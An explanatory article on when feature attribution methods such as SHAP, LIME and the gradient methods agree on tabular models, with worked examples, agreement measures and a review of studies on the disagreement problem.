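# When feature attribution methods give consistent results on tabular data

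## What do attribution methods compute, and what counts as consistency?

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to the output. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a criminal defendant, and each column is a feature of the case, such as income, age or number of prior crimes. A model trained on past rows takes the features of a new row as inputs and returns a number, often the probability of an outcome like default. The attribution is a list of scores, one per column.

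Two public datasets, German Credit and COMPAS, recur in the research, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses both. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants and twenty features, including credit history, account balance and employment. Its label is high or low credit risk. The paper's version of COMPAS has 4,937 defendants and seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, length of stay in jail, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Its label is the high or low risk rating that the commercial COMPAS software gave each defendant.

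For the arithmetic, an invented lender is easier to follow. Its model has two features, yearly income in thousands and missed payments in the past year:

score = 0.02 × income − 0.3 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40 and two missed payments scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The average applicant, with an income of 50 and one missed payment, scores 0.7. The lender refuses the first applicant, who wants to know why. The standard attribution methods give different answers, even though the model is small enough to explain without special software.

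### Perturbing the input: LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model near one row with a linear model that a person can read. LIME generates a few thousand artificial rows, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to rows closer to the one being explained. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, and the coefficients are the attribution. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of features before fitting the regression and use only those.

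*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes how the tabular version draws its artificial rows from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of which row is being explained. Only the weights on the artificial rows make the explanation local. An applicant with a very unusual income has few artificial neighbours, and the kernel width determines how much distant rows influence the regression. The regression is also a ridge regression, so a penalty pulls its coefficients towards zero. None of this matters much for the lender's model, because a linear fit to a linear model recovers the model's weights, about 0.02 for income and about −0.3 for missed payments.

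*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. The rule requires a number v(S) for every subset S of the features, which is the prediction when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot make predictions from rows with missing values, so SHAP software fills in the unknown features with values from a background sample of data rows and averages the outputs. When features are correlated, the choice of whether those values should depend on the known features matters a good deal.

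Learning feature i on top of the subset S changes the prediction by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all subsets that lack i. With d features in total,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials count the possible orders of the features. When the features are revealed one at a time, the prediction can change at each step. The score φᵢ is the change when feature i is revealed, averaged over all d! orders.

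The refused applicant's two features can be revealed in only two orders. With nothing known, the prediction is the average score, 0.7. Revealing income first lowers it to 0.5, and revealing missed payments then lowers it to 0.2. In the other order, it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.2. In both orders, income changes the score by −0.2 and missed payments by −0.3, so those are the SHAP values. They add up to −0.5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's coefficients need not have it.

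The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so COMPAS's seven features have 128 subsets and German Credit's twenty have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and computes the scores with a weighted linear regression. LIME also fits a weighted linear regression, but its user picks the kernel that sets the weights, whereas Lundberg and Lee derived the one set of weights for which the regression yields Shapley values.

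### Following the slope: gradient methods

Four more local methods use the slope of the model's output. They suit logistic regression and neural networks, but not random forests, whose output changes in steps and so has zero slope almost everywhere. All four were developed on neural networks, mostly image classifiers, where each feature is a pixel.

The plain gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, computed at the row being explained. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat it as the weight vector of a linear approximation to the model near that row. If a feature has a large derivative, a small change in that feature is enough to move the output.

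Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Zero can mean black for a pixel, but in a table it may be an ordinary value (no missed payments), an absurd one (an age of zero for a defendant) or, after standardisation, the feature's average.

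Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

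IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raised a different problem with the plain gradient, which can change sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. For their image classifier, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed little. They judged this by eye because nobody had a correct answer to compare with.

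Here is what the six methods return for the refused applicant.

| Method | What the score measures | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope at the applicant, or averaged nearby | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| LIME | Slope of a weighted linear fit | about 0.02 | about −0.30 |
| Gradient times input | Estimated contribution compared with zero | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline at the average applicant | Contribution compared with the baseline | −0.20 | −0.30 |
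| SHAP | Contribution compared with the average prediction | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Gradient times input ranks income as the most important feature and counts it in the applicant's favour, while SHAP ranks it as the less important of two features that count against the applicant. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant's income of 40 with different baselines. It raises the score by 0.8 relative to an income of zero and lowers it by 0.2 relative to the average income of 50. The gradients are in different units from the other values in the table, so measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would make its gradient a thousand times smaller without changing what the model does.

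The last two rows match because the lender's model is simple, and an interaction between features can break the match. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley rule on the function min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and both baselines are zero. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, or (1, 0). Under the Shapley rule, whichever feature is changed from its baseline second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each receives ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

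*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method makes choices its users seldom see: what the absence of a feature means, what the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity a network passes back through its layers. The paper concludes that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. That seems right for the methods in the abstract, but less clearly right for a particular user. The applicant above wants to know why the lender turned them down when it accepts others, and a comparison with zero income doesn't help explain that.

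### Scores for the model as a whole

The methods so far are local, meaning they produce a separate attribution for each row. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* distinguishes these from global methods, which describe the model's average behaviour across a dataset. Two global methods come up often in work on consistency.

Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling breaks the association between the feature and the outcome but preserves the feature's own distribution. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after the shuffle by the loss before it. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. *Introduction to Feature Importance* points out that the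 procedure takes little compute for large models because it needs no retraining.

Unlike SHAP or LIME, permutation importance uses the true outcomes, so it measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Suppose a model relies on a column of pure noise. On fresh data, shuffling that column doesn't change the expected error, so the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before is 1. SHAP would still give the column a nonzero score because it affects every prediction.

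A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The plot for income gives the model's average prediction with every applicant's income set to 30, then to 31, 32 and so on. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* applies this to a model of daily bicycle rentals, where the curve rises with temperature up to about 20 degrees, flattens, and dips slightly around 30. Turning the curve into an attribution takes one more step, such as measuring how much it varies. By that measure, a flat curve means the feature has no importance, which can be badly wrong where features interact. If a higher value raises the prediction for half the rows and lowers it for the other half, the two effects cancel in the average.

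Averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows turns local scores into a global ranking, which studies often compare with permutation importance. SHAP values measure how much a feature contributes to the model's predictions, while permutation importance measures how much it contributes to accuracy, so some disagreement is expected even when both methods work correctly.

### Three kinds of consistency, and faithfulness

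A claim that attributions are consistent always involves holding some things fixed and varying another. Researchers vary at least three different things.

Agreement across methods keeps the model and the prediction fixed and changes the method. The table above is a small failure of it.

Run-to-run stability keeps the method fixed as well and compares repeated runs. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involve no random draws, so they pass this test automatically, and passing doesn't count in their favor. LIME, SmoothGrad, Kernel SHAP on sampled subsets and permutation importance depend on random numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this noise because distant samples get little weight. Larger samples also reduce the noise. Krishna and colleagues raised their sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing,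 or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so that the disagreement they measured between methods would not just be sampling noise.

To test agreement across models, researchers keep the data and the attribution method fixed and change the model. Many different models may fit one dataset about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature within that set, since a feature that one good model needs may be useless to another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also computes importance over the whole set of good models, on the grounds that a single model's ranking is too unstable to represent the data.

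Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution describes what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues require it only locally, meaning that the explanation has to match the model's behaviour near the row in question, where a feature that hardly matters overall may be important. None of the three kinds of consistency implies faithfulness. A method that always gave age a score of 1 and every other feature 0, whatever the model, would be consistent in all three ways without describing the model. It would return the same attribution on every run and for every model in the Rashomon set, and two copies of it under different names would agree completely.

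Faithful attributions can also be inconsistent. If one accurate model predicts default from income and another from account balance, which tends to rise with income, faithful attributions for the two models have to differ. A method that gave both models the same attributions would be unfaithful to at least one of them. Two faithful methods can also give different results for a single model when they measure different quantities, as happened with the applicant's income.

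Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" in another sense, as the name of one of the axioms from which they derive SHAP. Under this axiom, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present, the feature's score must not fall. Satisfying the axiom does not guarantee any of the three properties above.

### Six measures of agreement

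Raw scores are a poor basis for judging agreement between methods because they can measure different quantities, such as a slope per thousand of income and a share of a prediction gap. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 considered scores from different methods not directly comparable. Twenty-one counted a different set of top features as a disagreement, 19 counted a different sign, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, including one who wanted to know whether salary outranked credit score in loan approvals. Another participant recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and the other showed it counting against it.

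Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, each equal to 1 when two attributions match fully in the respect it covers. Four of them concern the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores in absolute value. The other two cover a set of features that the user chooses, which can be all of them. To see them at work, take two attributions over five features:

A = (0.40, −0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01)

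B = (0.10, −0.35, 0.25, −0.12, 0.02)

The order of the features by absolute size is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in A and 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 in B. The results below use k = 3 for the top-k measures and all five features for the other two measures.

| Measure | Definition | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Number of features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign in both | 2/3 |
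| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features at the same position in both | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, requiring both sign and position to match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order | 0.7 |

The top-3 sets are {1, 2, 3} in A and {2, 3, 4} in B. They share features 2 and 3, whose signs match, so the overlap is 2/3 whether or not signs are required to match. Feature 2 is second in A and first in B, and feature 3 is third in A and second in B, so no top-3 position matches. The ranks of the five features differ by 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The squared differences add up to 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4. The two rankings order seven of the ten pairs of features the same way. The other three pairs are feature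 1 with each of features 2, 3 and 4.

A and B rank features 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the same order and differ only in where they place feature 1, which is first in A and fourth in B. This moves features 2, 3 and 4 up one place each in B, so rank agreement falls to zero, and a reader who saw only that score would think the two explanations were unrelated.

The choice of k matters as much as the choice of measure. At k = 1, all four top-k measures are 0. At k = 4, the two sets contain the same features, so feature agreement is 1. Rank agreement is still 0, and sign agreement is 3/4 because feature 4 has changed sign. Ranking by signed value instead of absolute value, an easy coding mistake, would double the rank correlation to 0.8.

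The measures also differ in the values expected by chance. Two random rankings have an expected rank correlation of 0 and an expected pairwise agreement of 0.5. Their expected feature agreement on the top k of d features is k/d, which is 0.6 for the top three of five. The feature agreement of 2/3 in the table is therefore barely better than chance. An analyst could truthfully report either that A and B have the same top four features or that they rank none of those four in the same position. A claim that two methods are consistent therefore means little without the measure, k, and the number of features.

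## How often do methods disagree on tabular data?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them (84 per cent) had seen two attribution methods conflict. Their 2022 paper named this the disagreement problem, and a journal version followed in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Because interviews can't show how large these conflicts are or how many predictions they affect, Krishna and colleagues also ran an experiment on the COMPAS and German Credit datasets.

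### Fifteen pairs of methods on two datasets

For each dataset they trained a logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a neural network with three hidden layers. They also trained two tree-based models. A random forest averages many decision trees, while gradient-boosted trees add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then explained predictions for 1,198 defendants and 200 loan applicants who were not in the training data.

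Krishna and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on all four models, but ran the four gradient methods only on logistic regression and the neural network. Those two models therefore have six attributions per row and 15 pairs of methods to compare, while each tree model has only one pair. They used 2,000 samples for the methods that need a sample size. For Kernel SHAP on COMPAS, that is many times the 128 possible feature subsets, so sampling noise can explain little of its disagreement with the other methods.

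The paper counts a disagreement as non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other five measures is below 0.75. Some of these cut-offs are stricter than others. The table compares them with the average scores for two random rankings of COMPAS's seven features. It uses k = 5 for the top-k measures, as Krishna and colleagues did in their main comparison, and treats each sign as a coin flip.

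| Measure | Average for random rankings | Cut-off for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.50 |

For the neural network on COMPAS, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, but random rankings also score highest on those two. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 here because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the methods agree.

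Rank agreement fell as k rose, meaning the methods matched more often near the top of the list than further down. The measure itself does not produce the fall, since the expected score for random rankings is 1/7 at every k. The closer match at the top is somewhat reassuring for a user who only wants the main reason for a prediction.

Some of the mismatches were also only slight differences in rank. In an additional analysis, Krishna and colleagues gave partial credit to shared top-k features whose positions differed slightly between two explanations, and agreement on COMPAS rose. A rise was almost certain because this score can never be lower than the strict one, but the difference can be large. For example, attributions A and B from the previous section have a rank agreement of 0 at k = 3 and a partial-credit score of 0.44.

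For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features higher where the other ranked them lower. This doesn't establish how often each pair disagreed, because "multiple" could be a small share of the 1,198 defendants. For comparison, two unrelated rankings of seven features would have a negative correlation nearly half the time.

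Across measures, models and values of k, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. The four pairings across these two groups consistently disagreed more, as expected if the first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey summarise the experiment as finding median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable, but their summary omits the two pairs that agreed.

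According to Sarpong and Commey, disagreement points to a problem with a method only when both attributions use the same baseline, rule for absent features and sampling. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured, such as that between the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP, doesn't meet that condition. This disagreement is still a practical problem for a loan applicant who receives one of the two explanations without knowing which quantity it measures.

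### Two tentative trends

This experiment is one source of the advice to use simple models and few features to get consistent explanations. Krishna and colleagues offered both ideas as possible interpretations of trends in their results, but they had not set out to test either one.

On both datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. The researchers suggested that disagreement "may increase with model complexity", because a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, as LIME tries to do, and the contributions of its features are harder to separate. Different methods might then make different errors.

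The evidence for this is limited. It comes from one linear and one non-linear model per dataset, and in some of the comparisons the methods disagreed about as much on one as on the other. Disagreement was also similar for the random forest and the boosted trees, but only one pair of methods was available for them. The neural network was the least accurate of the four models on both datasets, at 0.73 on COMPAS and 0.64 on German Credit, so it differed from the others in more than complexity. The proposed mechanism also explains only disagreement that comes from error. The lender's model in the previous section was linear and had two features, and correct calculations still ranked income differently.

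The idea that methods agree more when there are few features came from comparing datasets. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower on German Credit, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS, which has seven, both for the top quarter of features and for all of them. Krishna and colleagues suggested that this may be because more features allow more combinations of rank and sign, in which case the gap partly reflects how the scores behave. The two datasets also differ in many other ways that could affect agreement.

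A later comparison added two larger datasets, on forest cover (54 features) and gas concentrations (128 features). It tested the methods on neural networks, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and Kernel SHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods on the 128-feature data. If the number of features mattered as much as the first comparison implied, a clearer trend should have appeared over that range.

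### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people five pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS neural network and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. Thirteen participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews.

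Participants said in 68 per cent of their answers that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked defendants on whom the methods disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. It does suggest that the measures capture differences people notice. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, while everyone who compared it with integrated gradients thought they disagreed to some extent.

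Participants who saw a conflict could pick one of the two explanations or answer that it depends, and 38 per cent of responses were that it depends. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. The preference for Kernel SHAP was stronger in industry, at 80 per cent, than among academics, at 60 per cent.

Participants' reasons for choosing a method had little to do with the model being explained. In 33 per cent of the reasons, they cited the method's theory or its publication date, on the view that newer is better. In another 32 per cent, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition, and in 23 per cent, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants who chose Kernel SHAP cited familiarity in a quarter of their reasons.

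Theory is a fair reason to choose a method when it shows that the method answers the user's question. Choosing by intuition is riskier, because people use explanations partly to find out when a model relies on something it shouldn't. One participant noted that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could indicate bias in the data. Someone looking for a plausible explanation might have rejected that one.

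Perhaps the best answer came from a participant who declined to choose, saying it depended on whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline individual or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. The two groups of gradient methods differ in exactly this way, but none of the common reasons involved this distinction.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 19 of the participants about their own work. Fourteen had seen methods disagree, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to it. Of the fourteen, seven settled conflicts with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another five had no way to settle them, bringing the total for these two groups to twelve people (86 per cent). The remaining two would try to measure how well each explanation fits the model.

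### SHAP against LIME in recent studies

Recent work mostly compares SHAP with LIME, the two methods that participants in the online study used most. Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe their design in unusual detail in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a credit-risk audit from August 2026. They used 32,581 loan applications, with 17 columns after encoding, and a model that combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value over 100 test applicants and compared this ranking with a LIME ranking based on 50 applicants.

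SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Two random rankings of 17 features would share about six, and would share eight or more roughly one time in twenty, so this overlap is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Pratama and Tseng report a Kendall's tau of 0.43 for the order of the eight shared features. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. With so few features, unrelated rankings could easily produce that value (p = 0.18).

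Agreement was worse at the top of the list, where the two methods shared only one of their top three features. The applicant's home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The tau of 0.43 doesn't reflect this gap because it covers only the eight features in both top tens.

One plausible cause is that LIME's coefficient reflects the effect of being a homeowner, while the average absolute SHAP value also depends on how many applicants are homeowners. Suppose a model adds up its features' effects, and owning a home changes the score by β. The average absolute SHAP value is 0.5β if half the applicants own their homes but 0.18β if one in ten does, even though β is the same.

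The disagreement mattered in practice because the system that Pratama and Tseng built rescales the SHAP and LIME scores, averages them, and passes the top four features to a language model that writes the reasons for the credit decision. They concluded that averaging two rankings with different orders produces a third ranking that isn't a consensus. A single method applied to the five component models gave more consistent results than two methods applied to the whole ensemble. On average, the components shared 8.6 of their top ten features, with a tau of 0.78.

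Results on German Credit are similar. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that, for tree-based models, LIME shared six of its top ten features with SHAP. If the data kept its twenty original columns, random rankings would share five on average. Three versions of SHAP had the same top ten. Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values, gave seven of those ten features the same rank. Adding a second version of SHAP therefore gives an analyst very little independent evidence.

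Even versions of SHAP can disagree on harder models. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) compares Deep SHAP, an approximation designed for neural networks, with Kernel SHAP on a neural network that detects financial fraud from sequences of records. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.49 on 200 observations. This correlation doesn't measure the share of rankings that match, although the paper describes it as agreement on about half of them. The result is more troubling than a disagreement between SHAP and LIME because both versions are supposed to estimate Shapley values for the same model.

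Agreement varies widely across medical studies. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (May 2026), SHAP and LIME had the same top three features: a measure of how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age. Their rescaled scores were also close, at 0.65 and 0.66 for diabetes and 0.55 and 0.45 for age. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (August 2026) used 353,680 records and found almost no agreement between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, with the highest pairwise rank correlation at 0.11. Disagreement with permutation importance is unsurprising, but SHAP and LIME agreed no better with each other. The two studies measured agreement differently, however, and two methods can share their top three features even if their rankings of the remaining features are only weakly correlated.

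Two other studies from 2026 compare several models on the same data, and their results suggest that simpler models don't produce more agreement. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five models on 12 features from 615 patients and compared SHAP with LIME for each of four diagnoses. SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, compared with about two expected from random rankings. The average overlap was lowest for logistic regression, at 2.5, and highest for the random forest, at 4.0.

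In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, Ay Gul (2026) used electrical signals from around people's eyes to predict where they were looking. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.24 for a single decision tree and between 0.72 and 0.83 for three models that each combined many trees.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of simplicity. Alalawi computed exact SHAP values for the tree-based models but used an approximation with 30 background points for logistic regression, so the version of SHAP changed along with the model. Both studies also took their LIME scores from selected cases, so some of the disagreement with SHAP could come from the choice of cases.

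## When must different methods agree?

Studies on real data rarely change one condition at a time, so they can't show which conditions guarantee agreement. A model small enough to work out by hand can. Take a linear model with two independent features, both with a mean of 0:

f = 3a + b

In the row where a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so it ranks a first. SHAP, and integrated gradients with the mean as the baseline, multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean. They give 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b, so they rank b first. The rankings are reversed even though the model has only two features and no interactions, the features are uncorrelated, and the attributions have no sampling error.

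Both rankings are right. A small change in a moves the output three times as far as the same change in b, but this row's output is above average mostly because its b is so high. So no condition on the data or the model can make all attribution methods agree, and agreement can be guaranteed only for methods that measure the same quantity.

Averaging over many rows can hide the conflict. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, their average absolute SHAP values are about 2.4 for a and 0.8 for b, which ranks them in the same order as the gradient does. A study that compares global rankings would report perfect agreement on this model, even though the two methods give contradictory explanations for the row above.

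### Three ways to count an interaction

To work out which methods measure the same quantity, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, start from functional decomposition, which rewrites any model as a sum of simpler parts:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the prediction when no features are known. Each fᵢ is a main effect, which depends on only one feature, and the later terms are interactions between two or more features. The calculation starts with small sets of features and moves to larger ones. The term for a set S is v(S) from the SHAP formula, the prediction when only the features in S are known, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of S. An additive model has only the constant and the main effects.

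Attribution methods differ in how much of each interaction they credit to a feature. A pure effect ignores interactions and measures what the feature contributes when no other feature is known. A full effect measures what is lost by masking the feature when all the others are known, so it includes every interaction the feature takes part in. A partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved. An interaction between k features therefore has a weight of 0 in a pure effect, 1/k in a partial effect and 1 in a full effect.

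Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the weights with this model, whose three features are independent and have a mean of 0:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

At the row (1, −1, 1), both interaction terms equal −1. The three ways of counting them give these scores:

| Interactions counted | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| In equal shares (partial) | 0.17 | −1.83 | 0.67 |
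| In full | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The first feature's attribution is positive in the first two rows and negative in the third. All three calculations are exact and mask features in the same way.

This happens with real models too. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. Permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The model predicts rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days, so the feature strongly affects the prediction at a given hour but hardly changes the average over all hours.

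In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) treat it as a flaw in SHAP that partial counting can give credit to features the model ignores for the row being explained. In their example, a model uses one pair of features when a switch feature is at or below zero and a different pair when it is above. SHAP gives credit to all four, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. Suppose the switch is equally likely to be on either side, and an ignored feature would have added 1 to the output if the model had used it. That feature's pure effect is 0.5, its SHAP value is 0.25 and its full effect is 0.

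Amoukou and Brunel argue that a feature the model doesn't use for a row should score zero there. This requirement is reasonable when the goal is to explain what the model did with that row, and the full effect meets it in this example. SHAP measures something different, because its comparison includes rows on the other side of the switch.

### Where each method fits

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines disagreement using a version of this framework with three choices. One is how to count interactions. Another is masking, which can use a baseline, marginal values or conditional values. The third is behaviour, the aspect of the model that the scores describe, which can be a single prediction (local), the variance of the predictions (sensitivity) or the model's expected loss (risk). The table shows where some common methods fit in this framework.

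| Method | Masking | Behaviour | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, measured from its average | Marginal | Local | Pure |
| SHAP, marginal version | Marginal | Local | Partial |
| SHAP, conditional version | Conditional | Local | Partial |
| Occlusion, which resets one feature to a baseline | Baseline | Local | Full |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Risk | Full |
| Conditional feature importance | Conditional | Risk | Full |

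Conditional feature importance resembles permutation importance but replaces a feature's values with ones that are plausible given the row's other features.

Herbinger and colleagues count two attributions as disagreeing only if they describe the same behaviour and differ because of masking or the treatment of interactions. Any gap between SHAP and permutation importance, such as the one in the diabetes study, therefore doesn't count. This definition is narrower than what practitioners mean by disagreement, but it makes it possible to state exactly when methods must agree.

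### The two sources of disagreement

The first theorem in GRANITE covers two methods with the same masking and behaviour that count interactions differently. Their scores for feature i differ by

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ [ w₁(S) − w₂(S) ] × Δ(S)

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. The weights w are the 0, 1/k or 1 described above, and Δ(S) is the interaction within S. For a pair of features,

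Δ({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

which is the effect of learning both features minus the effects of learning each one alone. If every Δ is zero, the two methods must give the same scores. The converse doesn't hold, because interactions can cancel or happen to be zero at a particular row, so agreement on one prediction doesn't prove that the model lacks interactions.

GRANITE's third theorem covers two methods that count interactions in the same way but use marginal and conditional masking. Let r be the probability density of the masked features' values given the known features, divided by their density without that knowledge. For a local explanation, the two masked predictions differ by

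δ(x, S) = E[ (r − 1) × F(x_S, X₋S) ]

where x_S stands for the known values, X₋S stands for the masked features, and the average uses their marginal distribution. The difference between the two attributions is what the method would return if it explained δ instead of the model. When the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest. Then r is 1 everywhere, δ is 0 and the attributions match, however strong the interactions are.

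Herbinger and colleagues combine both sources of disagreement in one toy model:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₄ is normal with a variance of 1 and a mean equal to X₃, so those two features are dependent. For the row in which all four features equal 1, the output is 6 and the average output is 0. The six combinations of masking and counting give these scores:

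| Masking | Interactions | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Partial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional | Pure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Conditional | Partial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Conditional | Full | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0 |

The disagreement over X₁ and X₂ comes entirely from their interaction, and masking does not affect it. When X₂ is unknown, the term 3X₁X₂ averages to zero, so a pure effect gives X₁ none of the term's 3 points, while a full effect gives it all 3.

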